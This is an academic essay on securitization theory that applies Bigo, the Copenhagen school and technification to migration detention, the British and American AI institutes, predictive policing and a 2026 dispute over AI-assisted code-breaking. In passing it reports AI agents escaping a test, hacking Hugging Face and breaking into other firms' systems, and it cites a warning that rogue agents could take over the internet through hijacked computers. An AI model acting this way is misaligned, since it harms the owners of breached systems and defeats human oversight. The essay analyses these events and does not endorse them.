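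Bigo calls this way of governing a "governmentality of unease". Michel Foucault used "governmentality" to describe how authorities govern people through knowledge and procedures, such as statistics and files, more than through direct commands. The unease is a vague, constant worry that the professionals offer to manage. Nobody has to plan this way of governing. An official may add a field to a database just to keep tidier records, but the field can create a new group of suspects.

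For this reason, Bigo's colleagues study tools as closely as speeches. Balzacq and colleagues argue that every security tool has an idea of the threat built into it. The European Union's police and migration databases, for example, store identifying marks, so they favour policing that traces and locates individuals. They would be of little use to a government that thought the main danger was poverty in the countries migrants leave.

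Bigo argues in *Immigration controls and free movement in Europe* that market economies cannot control their borders effectively because they have to let goods, capital and services through. They can still sort people, and the tools help them do so. Bigo calls this sorting the "ban-opticon", a play on the panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch every inmate. Officials use profiles to pick out a minority for exclusion, while everyone else travels freely and feels protected.

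### How France came to detain migrants

*Moving Forward Together* (Bourbeau, 2014) offers a fairly detailed test of these ideas by comparing French ministers' speeches on migration with what officials were doing. In July 1992 the French parliament passed a law recognizing the existing practice of detaining migrants. France had about eighty detention centres in the early 1990s, where officials could hold a migrant for up to twenty days.

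By then, ministers were describing irregular migration as a threat to the nation, although asylum applications had fallen from 61,000 in 1989 to 29,000 in 1992. The speeches became more dramatic after the right won the 1993 election, and the interior minister, Charles Pasqua, warned that national cohesion might "explode".

The French Socialists returned to power in June 1997 and spoke about migration much more gently. The number of people detained still rose, from about 5,000 in 1996 to more than 7,000 in 1998. In February 2001 a freighter carrying 910 Kurdish migrants ran aground on the Riviera. The prime minister made no speech about a threat to France, but within hours the authorities had turned a nearby military base into a detention centre.

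Some of the detention took place in "waiting zones" at airports and ports. As Balzacq and colleagues explain, a person there is on French soil but has not legally entered France, and so has weaker rights to see a judge or to appeal. A person taken to a hospital can still legally be in the zone. Parliament created the zones and their rules through ordinary legislation, without declaring an emergency.

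The French case supports Bigo's claim that routines persist, although part of the rise in detentions may reflect more arrivals. It is less clear that the routines came first. Detention preceded the 1992 law, but Bourbeau does not show that it preceded all the alarming talk. He also thinks speeches like Pasqua's changed policy, and concludes that declarations and routines reinforced each other.

### What should be different if Bigo is right?

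Bigo's account and the Copenhagen model of securitization lead to different expectations:

| | Copenhagen model | Bigo's account |
|---|---|---|
| When measures appear | After somebody declares a threat and an audience accepts it | Before a declaration, or without one |
| How separate dangers become connected | A speaker presents them together | Agencies that share data, staff and methods handle them together |
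| What happens when the alarm fades | The issue can return to normal politics | Budgets, databases and procedures continue |

The last row separates the two accounts less sharply than it seems to. Bourbeau notes that defenders of the Copenhagen model regard a security routine as urgency that has become institutional. An army, for example, does not have to keep justifying its existence, because everybody already accepts the reason for it. Evidence that a practice continued after an alarm faded therefore fits both accounts, unless the practice also began without an alarm.

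### Britain's institute changes its name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so a company whose models the institute tested was also a partner in economic policy.

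In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek, the institute would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and study criminal uses of AI alongside the Home Office. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although its original 2023 mandate had included social harms.

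The people in charge said little had changed. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security".

Hogarth had a reason to stress continuity, but the record partly supports him. By September 2023, the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. By early 2024, the institute was testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology. Kyle's speech gave a security label to work that was already under way, much as the French law of 1992 recognized existing detention. The speech also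 had an effect of its own, because the institute had previously listed societal impacts among the things it tested.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute at an international summit in November 2023, after months of public warnings about AI, including the statement on extinction. The British case therefore does not show that security measures can do without any declarations. The Copenhagen model explains this beginning quite well, while Bigo's account better explains the fifteen months that followed.

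Kyle's list looks like a security continuum. Biological weapons traditionally concern defence officials, while fraud concerns the police, and the institute now deals with both. Bigo found the same mixing of internal and external security in border control, but the connection here is less artificial than the one between refugees and terrorists. A single model might help one user to write fraudulent messages and another to plan an attack, so it makes sense for one laboratory to test for both, though this doesn't mean that both dangers call for the same response.

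Critics thought the new name marked a real change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told UKAuthority that the government seemed to be turning away from safety and towards national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it saw as a sign of growing interest in using advanced AI for defence. If so, an institute created to examine AI as a danger might also help the armed forces adopt it.

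Ministers were still concerned about danger from AI itself. Kyle told the Commons that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the institute would test open and closed models and share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly for their abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

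In November 2024 the American institute also began leading a taskforce on AI and national security, with members from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. Security agencies therefore took part in its work more than six months before it changed its name.

On 3 June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", which is close to what a critic of securitization might say. But he told the centre to focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems. The British and American institutes ended up with similar lists of dangers, although the British government had removed "safety" from its institute's name to emphasize security and the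 Americans removed it to emphasize innovation.

The American list soon grew to include political bias. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered their performance, cost, resistance to attack and how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views. Security flaws and political bias are separate problems, but the centre measured both in the same report and attributed both to a rival's product. Bigo's account leads us to expect such links. But Lutnick had asked for an assessment of foreign AI, so the professionals were not acting on their own initiative.

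Both institutes survived a change of government. British ministers in early 2025 talked mostly about growth, and TechRadar reports that the government's Plan for Change did not contain the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, but his administration kept the institute and its testing role. His June 2026 executive order added classified tests of hacking abilities. This fits Bigo's claim that organizations outlast the alarm that created them. But three years is a short time, and both governments could still have thought the danger was real.

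### People, methods and lists

Bigo expects members of a field to carry their habits from one employer to the next, and many people in AI testing have moved between companies and governments. Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

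Testing methods also spread between organizations. In May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, and researchers in companies, nonprofits and the American institute have used it. Categories of danger have spread in a similar way. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety policies in late 2023 that covered weapons of mass destruction and AI systems acting on their own, and the institutes' tests and the EU's code of practice later covered much the same dangers.

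This may only mean that competent people agreed about the worst dangers. In Bigo's approach, researchers also ask who lost the argument. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, speak for one group that thinks it did. They argue that AI companies and safety organizations borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from traditional safety engineering and weakened their meaning. In their view, this makes it easier to approve military AI that would fail older engineering standards. Both work for the AI Now Institute, which also wants to influence how governments judge AI, so they are competitors in the field they criticize.

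Tests can also shape what officials regard as dangerous. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) studied Norway's national warning system for digital infrastructure, which uses machine learning to detect unusual activity on networks. The designers wanted it to find threats automatically, but interviews with operators and strategists showed that it produced new uncertainty and that operators had to keep deciding which irregularities counted as threats. Aanonsen found something similar in the EU's certification scheme for cybersecurity products, where assessors turn disputed judgements into scores.

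AI testers face the same problem. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of a set of difficult biology questions correctly. Somebody has to decide whether this means it could help a terrorist, and what score counts as dangerous. If the threshold is 70, a score of 71 can cause alarm even though 69 would have been reassuring. Even when a dangerous ability is real, the testers' choices affect when a government notices it, and abilities that nobody tests for may go unnoticed.

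PRIO describes how older habits shaped British policy on AI security. Machine learning had been used quietly in cybersecurity for years before ChatGPT caused what some officials called a "Sputnik moment". Policymakers then hurried to fit the new systems into their existing cybersecurity frameworks. Officials with different frameworks might have treated ChatGPT first as a problem for schools or labour policy.

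### Predicting burglaries in Los Angeles

Bigo's tradition has much more to say about AI as a tool of security. PredPol, which Bigo discusses in *The Future Perfect of Suspicion and Prediction as a Dispositive of Security* (2024), was a program that told police where to patrol. Its designers adapted a method for predicting the aftershocks of earthquakes. It divided a city into boxes about 150 metres wide and estimated the rate of crime in each:

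λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual crime rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. The number θ is how many further crimes each crime leads to on average, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary raises the expected rate by 0.02 crimes a day at first and by about half as much a week later. The police then patrolled the boxes with the highest rates. Los Angeles police began using the method in 2011 and did not need anyone to declare burglary an emergency first.

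Bigo objects that such programs replace causes with correlations. In Bigo and Delmas-Marty's published conversation, *The State and Surveillance*, he describes a "grammar of the future perfect", in which the authorities treat a crime as something that will have happened unless they act now. A prediction may also help confirm itself. If officers record more crime in the boxes they patrol, the program will send them back there. PredPol's developers tried to limit this by relying on crimes that victims report, such as burglary, instead of drug arrests.

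The evidence on whether PredPol worked is mixed. A field trial in Los Angeles, whose authors included the company's founders, found that patrols guided by the method reduced crime by about 7 per cent. The Markup, a news site, later examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

PredPol fits Bigo's account imperfectly. Bigo is mainly concerned with lists of suspicious people, and PredPol flagged places, although people who live in a flagged place may face more police stops. Budgets can also end a security routine, not just preserve it. Los Angeles dropped the program in April 2020, citing the cost of the pandemic, and the company closed at the end of 2023.

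Amnesty International's *Global* (2026) reports that police, welfare and migration authorities still widely use profiles to judge who is likely to break a rule, and increasingly automate this profiling with AI. Amnesty International wants governments to ban such systems because it considers them incompatible with human rights law.

### Why do Bigo's followers mostly study tools?

Research in this tradition began with police and border agencies. These agencies adopted databases, then profiling software and now AI, so the same researchers could follow them from one technology to the next. The researchers also care about the people whom security measures harm. They can interview a traveller whom a border algorithm rejected, but a test of a model's hacking skills leaves no comparable person to interview.

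Bigo also seems to distrust claims that AI is a catastrophic threat. In his 2024 article he contrasts well-founded warnings about the environment and nuclear weapons with scenarios in which AI replaces the human species. He thinks the AI scenarios distract people from structural problems and serve existing forms of power. His suspicion was reasonable, but he did not examine the technical arguments. Loss of control has become harder to dismiss as a story told by security professionals since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026.

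Some of the tradition's findings apply to AI. Agencies do fit new dangers into old categories, and testing standards do contain judgements about which harms matter. The idea of unease applies less well, because security professionals did not create most of the public's worry about AI. That worry comes more from scientists, company executives and people's own concerns about work and children. AI companies also have more power than migrants in a waiting zone, who cannot refuse detention. The companies agreed to the tests, help to design them and can hire lawyers, and the government often depends on them in testing even though it is supposed to watch them.

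### When everything becomes security

Bourbeau complains that scholars of routine give little guidance on how to tell a security practice from any other kind. NIST, for example, tests AI models for hacking skills, but it also maintains the US standards for length and time. If every official procedure that reduces a danger counts as securitization, then checking the accuracy of a shop's scales counts too.

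Balzacq and colleagues partly answer this question by defining a security tool as one that embodies an image of a threat and organizes public action around it. This definition excludes the scales but probably includes a smoke alarm. A stricter test might also require that security agencies take part, or that the practice justify surveillance or coercion. The institutes' joint work with defence and intelligence agencies would meet the first of these conditions, while a general study of whether chatbots give accurate answers would meet neither.

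Bourbeau also thinks the focus on professionals leaves out people who speak with authority but hold no security post. This is a serious gap for AI, where a former employee's essay and a statement by scientists did much to frame the debate.

Sudden interventions are harder still for Bigo's account to explain. The American institute had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024, but that routine does not explain why the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to two of them. Politicians also made the most visible changes to the institutes. Kyle and Lutnick chose the new names and announced them after elections had brought new governments to power.

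Scholars of routine reply that exceptional measures depend on existing procedures. Huysmans, who studied asylum policy in the European Union, argues that security responses build on earlier developments. French officials could detain 910 people within hours because detaining migrants was already normal. The order against Anthropic likewise used a type of letter that the Commerce Department had often sent to chip exporters, and the department already had a centre that could evaluate the models.

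This reply explains why the department could act quickly and why it used an export control letter, but not why officials acted in June or why they chose Anthropic. Britain's institute had tested the company's models for about as long, but the order to restrict them came from Washington.

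## Has AI become a security question that only experts may judge?

The people who test AI models draw authority from their official or company posts, and also from understanding results that most voters and ministers cannot follow. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Hansen and Nissenbaum call the use of expert authority *technification*. A speaker technifies an issue by presenting it as one that only people with technical knowledge can settle.

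The 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated hacking as a minor case because it had "no cascading effects on other security issues". By 2009, when Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about computer networks, the United States had a national strategy for securing cyberspace and NATO was backing a cyber defence centre in Estonia. They argued that cyber security had become a field of its own, in which speakers combined technification with two other ways of making a threat persuasive.

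### Disasters that have not happened

One is *hypersecuritization*, in which a speaker warns of a rapid chain of disasters. In a 1996 exercise, the research organization RAND imagined Russians looting Western banks online while computer viruses crashed planes and trains and airbases lost power. Nothing on this scale had ever happened, so people who warned about cyberwar had no equivalent of Hiroshima to point to and had to borrow a comparison, such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

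The lack of precedent makes such warnings easy to dismiss as exaggerated. It also makes them hard to refute, because nobody can show that the disaster could not happen. Buzan included exaggeration in his definition of hypersecuritization, but Hansen and Nissenbaum removed it because a scholar can't call a threat exaggerated without knowing how large it really is.

They call the other *everyday security practices*, in which speakers connect the threat to things that have happened to ordinary people. Someone whose credit card number has been stolen may find RAND's bank robbery easier to believe. Speakers also ask people to help, for example by updating their software, and treat those who don't as a danger, since criminals can use a carelessly protected computer to attack others.

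### Estonia in 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from a park in central Tallinn to a military graveyard. Many members of the Russian minority saw this as an attack on their place in the country. Large demonstrations followed. Police arrested 1,300 people, about 100 people were injured and one died. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites, including those of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks, with so much traffic that the sites stopped working.

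Estonia's defence minister called the attacks "a national security situation", and a government consultant said the attackers wanted to send the country back to the Stone Age. The *New York Times* wrote of the first real war in cyberspace. Estonians could not bank online or read the news, so foreign readers could easily imagine the same happening to them. Computer experts described the scale of the threat, saying that the traffic came from about fifty countries and that, by one estimate, the attackers' software had infected up to a quarter of the world's computers.

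The three elements reinforced one another. Alarm about war made people listen to the experts, the experts' figures made the alarm sound factual, and the closed bank websites made both seem relevant to people elsewhere. The government's account in the international media never included the complaints of the Russian minority, as Hansen and Nissenbaum point out, and it treated a quarrel over history and citizenship as a problem of hackers and servers.

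But expert authority also limited what the government could achieve. Nobody could trace the attacks to the Russian state, and Estonia failed to persuade its NATO allies to treat them as an armed attack. The *Daily Mail* observed that "in Estonia no one died", and the attackers had not damaged the power supply or any other vital system.

### How technification works

Suppose a company withholds part of an AI model and a journalist asks a minister why. The minister replies that specialists have measured what the model can do, so the answer depends on knowledge that the journalist lacks. The minister also presents the specialists as serving safety, a goal that everyone shares, which makes them seem politically neutral. If an opposition politician then asks why the army may use the model when hospitals may not, the question sounds uninformed or like an attempt to play politics with safety, which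 makes it harder to ask even though nobody has banned it.

Hansen and Nissenbaum warn against confusing technification with desecuritization, which returns an issue to public argument. Technification keeps the issue out of public argument, though it can look like desecuritization because it replaces alarm with calm discussion among specialists. They think an openly declared emergency can be easier to challenge, because it draws attention to what the government is doing. Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, quote Hansen and Nissenbaum's description of a "double move out of the political realm", first into security and then into technical expertise.

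Technification depends on other people accepting a claim to knowledge, which may come from a professor or company with no security role. In Didier Bigo's account, authority depends more on position. A border officer who controls a database can stop a traveller without convincing anyone that she knows more than the traveller.

The two accounts differ on whether outsiders can join the argument by acquiring the necessary knowledge. They should be able to if technification keeps them out of the decision. But if their position keeps them out, even the world's leading specialist will be excluded without the right job or clearance.

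### Hospitals, scams and chatbots

Warnings about AI have often followed the pattern of hypersecuritization. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others wrote in August that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a similar warning from intelligence agencies in June: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

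These warnings have more evidence behind them than RAND's did. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the August letter followed several breaches involving advanced models, including the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That incident was far from a national disaster, but like the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, it was a small event that makes a larger one easier to imagine. For warnings that AI could destroy humanity, there is still no such event, only incidents in which systems briefly escaped control.

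Scams and deepfakes give people everyday experience of AI as a threat. In early 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fraudsters who had used AI to impersonate his colleagues. Such crimes make AI frightening in a way anyone with a bank account can understand. They also make employees part of the defence, since companies now train them to doubt a familiar face or voice.

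However, everyday harm is less closely connected to catastrophe for AI than for computer networks. In a network, the same security flaw might let a thief empty one account or an enemy close a bank. A deepfake scam mainly shows what criminals do with AI, so people learn little from it about whether a future system would obey its developers. The connection is weaker still for chatbots, because parents' worries about them lead towards consumer law and, as Max argued, people who know an AI product well may resist frightening claims about it.

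### Who decides that a model is dangerous?

Technification is clearest in capability evaluations, the tests developers use to decide whether a model is dangerously capable. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. The company planned to release Astra widely but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

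Somebody had to choose the threshold for "Critical", as with the government institutes' tests, even though the label sounds like a measurement. OpenAI also had to decide which safeguards were enough and whom to trust. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which set out its thresholds, even allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be sensible, but it is a judgement about competition and acceptable danger that cannot be made by testing the model.

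Companies such as OpenAI build AI systems, measure the danger and advise on what to do about it. Pharmaceutical companies also test their own products, but a regulator decides whether the results justify selling them. AI companies have usually had more control over whether to release their models, although government institutes now test many of them. The remedies AI companies recommend can also involve using more of their products. The signatories of the August letter predicted that companies would keep building models that can both carry out and prevent attacks, and said that AI was already helping defenders.

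The claim that the companies invent dangers to sell protection is too simple. Telling customers that a model is dangerous can advertise its power, but it can also frighten investors and invite regulation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public when Astra reached its threshold. The companies also have information that nobody else can get without their help, because they can test a model for months before outsiders see it.

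Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models, partly to find problems their own tests had missed. A rival has good reason to look for faults, but two companies that both want to release powerful models may share assumptions about what counts as safe. Lacy and Prince add that technification can hide the dangers experts overlook, as well as lend weight to those they announce.

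### AI and the mathematics of secrecy

A dispute over cryptography in late 2026 tested these ideas. Cryptography scrambles information so that only the intended recipient can read it. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) that the small padlock in a web browser means the connection is protected by very difficult mathematical puzzles. RSA, one widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a huge number, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different puzzle. Nobody has proved that either puzzle is as hard as it looks, so a clever enough method might solve them.

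In July, Anthropic published two AI-assisted results of this kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic described both openly.

Anthropic and OpenAI handled their later findings differently. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, was alarmed. Intelligence officials feared,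 among other things, that China might steal the work.

On 2 December the NSA advised the owners of systems that hold national secrets to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". Officials also said there was no immediate, widespread danger. Both statements could be true, but outsiders had no way to tell how much time they had.

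The *New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, and that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused, but Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

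### The companies' statement and Goldwasser's reply

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when" and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They did not name any affected system or announce a pause.

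They also defended the research itself, arguing that people learn to trust a cryptographic system by trying repeatedly to break it. In support, they cited Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, whose *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) had been published the day before. She welcomed coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepted that people who discover a weakness may need to delay publishing it while others repair their systems. But she distinguished caution about disclosure from slowing discovery, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

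The companies' own account supports Goldwasser. If two of them found weaknesses separately within months, a third group could probably do the same, and a pause in the United States would not stop it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting the field, but this argument does not depend on her motives.

There is still a reasonable case for a short pause. Theft makes Goldwasser's distinction harder to maintain, because a spy can steal an unpublished discovery. A delay could also give people time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI did not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and many hospitals and local governments will presumably take longer. The case weakens the longer the pause lasts, because rivals keep working and defenders lose the chance to find weaknesses first.

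### Who could contest the decision?

People outside the government and the companies had to rely on hints. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some reactions. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing and wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted people to replace that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

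| Group | What it knew in early December | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Their own findings | Refuse the request or challenge any formal order |
| Companies that officials had briefed | Some of the details | Urge others to act without saying exactly why |
| Other cryptographers | Official advice and informed guesses | Criticize the policy, but not check the danger |
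| People who rely on encryption | That some of it might be weak | Complain to companies or elected representatives |

Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that too few people could explain the problem in public. NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian understood that the people who knew more had promised secrecy and risked losing access if they spoke.

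Technification explains only part of this. Most people know too little mathematics to judge an attack on an elliptic curve, which probably kept many of them out of the debate. But Valsorda and other specialists had the knowledge and still could not examine the evidence. They were excluded because they lacked access, which fits Bigo's emphasis on position better. Hansen and Nissenbaum do mention the military and business secrecy around computer security, but technification is mainly about the divide between experts and laypeople. In this case, the government and companies were keeping information from experts.

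The NSA's goal was also less neutral than the word "security" suggests, because an agency that breaks foreign codes can benefit from a weakness it is supposed to help repair. According to Reuters, the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive AI code-breaking work, limit what commercial users could do and let the agency see significant findings first. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question that even expert mathematicians cannot answer without access to classified information.

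Outsiders may also find it harder to acquire the knowledge in future. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the academic cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) reports that Anthropic announced new limits on 8 December, which prohibit customers from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The company expected the limits to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, but admitted that they might block some legitimate mathematics. Grubbs warns that "the NSA could win the next Crypto War without firing a shot", referring to the long struggle over government control of encryption. Also on 8 December, Microsoft's president proposed that governments and national laboratories might keep the most dangerous AI abilities, including code-breaking, for themselves.

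If such limits spread, cryptographers would need an official post or a company's permission to use the best tools in their own field. The percentage of sessions affected, though small, is a poor measure of the harm, because the people who lose access may be the ones best able to check the companies' and the government's claims.

### An argument that nobody managed to close

A public fight broke out despite the secrecy. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that limits on research could leave Americans more exposed to attack. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that large companies and independent experts were making a similar case. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported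 that by 8 December the NSA was publicly denying that it wanted to slow AI. According to Grubbs, the agency said it was working with the companies to protect their research from foreign spies.

These critics could object to giving the NSA a first look without seeing the mathematics or knowing which curve was weak. But most of those who spoke were specialists or worked for organizations that follow technology closely. The request also gave courts little to review, because the NSA had apparently issued no formal order.

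Other disputes over AI have involved many more kinds of people. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings about AI's danger to humanity.

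The lawsuit is good evidence against a strong claim that experts have taken over the whole subject. The nonprofits sued under a law written for businesses in general and asked a judge, who need not be a computer scientist, to decide whether the companies may continue. They also turned the companies' authority against them, since an executive who has warned that AI could threaten humanity will find it awkward to call that fear uninformed in court. But the nonprofits still depended on expert warnings, and a judge would probably have to hear specialists before deciding how serious the danger is. The midterm campaigns, in which candidates argued about chatbots and electricity bills, required even less technical knowledge than the lawsuit.

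Technification has therefore gone much further in some parts of AI policy than in others. Voters can argue about children's chatbots from experience, but few can say whether a model deserves a "critical" rating, and almost nobody outside a small group could examine the December findings.

### Some judgements do need experts

Ignoring specialists would be a poor remedy. A confident amateur can misread a cryptographic proof, and political votes don't affect whether an elliptic curve is secure. Bad advice could also cause harm by rushing organizations into replacing vital systems.

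How much expertise people need to check a claim depends on the kind of evidence. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, contrasts the two July findings. The attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. The result on AES is a subtler gain in speed, and although a computer can help check a proof of it, specialists still have to confirm that the theorem means what its authors think it means.

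Companies could use this difference to make secret findings easier to judge. For example, independent cryptographers might choose a small test key and ask a company to break it without revealing the method. Success would give the public some evidence that the attack works, although it might not show how quickly the company could break a full-sized key. Independent specialists could also examine the method in confidence and publish their conclusions, so the public would not have to rely only on the NSA and the companies that made the discovery.

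Expertise in cryptography does not settle every question that cryptography raises. Goldwasser can judge how an attack works far better than most members of Congress. Her view that rivals will make the same discoveries is partly a judgement about other countries and companies, which intelligence officials may know more about. Deciding whether to accept months of extra risk to keep research open, and who should pay to replace old systems, means choosing between competing interests, which members of Congress can do without understanding elliptic curves.

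## When would emergency measures against AI be justified?

Securitization scholars can explain how a government came to treat AI as an emergency even if they don't know whether AI is dangerous. Critics see this as a serious gap, because if AI systems might soon escape human control, whether a warning about them is true matters more than who gave it and who accepted it.

### Can a threat be both real and constructed?

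*‘Securitization’ revisited* contrasts securitization theory with realism, the traditional school in international relations, which assumes that some things are threatening in themselves. Wæver thinks scholars of securitization should study what happens when people call something a security matter, and leave judging the size of the danger to people who know the subject. He did not mean that threats are imaginary. The 1998 book gives the example of a foreign tank, which might belong to an invading army or to a peacekeeping force. The tank is real in both cases, but whether it is hostile depends on the relationship between the two countries.

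Thierry Balzacq distinguishes "brute" threats, such as typhoons, which are the same whatever anyone says about them, from threats that depend on shared beliefs. The AI incidents of 2026 have elements of both. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, but people could describe this as a software fault, a crime or a warning to humanity. If a later system were able to shut down a power grid, it could do so however governments had classified it.

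Wæver's division of labour works well when scholars only describe, but less well when they also say that a government has overreacted, because that judgement depends on how large the danger was. The criminologist Ian Loader makes this point in a symposium on Rita Floyd's work (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, *The morality of security*, 2022). He compares research on securitization with research on "moral panics" about crime. In both fields, scholars tend to assume that the alarm is exaggerated without showing that it is, a habit he calls "critique by insinuation".

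### What if the danger is faster than politics?

Wæver generally prefers normal politics, mainly because he distrusts people in power. He wrote that they can always try to securitize an issue "to gain control over it". Baele and Thomson add that securitization can hinder long-term policy and put the blame on particular groups. But the 1998 book accepts that securitization is sometimes unavoidable, for example when a state faces an implacable aggressor.

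AI might be another exception if it moves faster than legislatures can. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By comparison, the EU needed more than three years to turn its proposal for an AI Act into law.

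VandeHei and Allen noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after that essay. This is weak evidence that normal politics is too slow, since eleven weeks is a short time for any legislature and this period included an election. Congress can also move quickly when its members agree. In March 2020, it passed a $2.2 trillion relief law within two weeks of the president declaring Covid-19 a national emergency.

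Washington's delay over AI seems to come more from disagreement than from slow procedure. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence". A president who bypassed Congress because its members were unconvinced would be using the emergency to win an argument, which is what Wæver feared.

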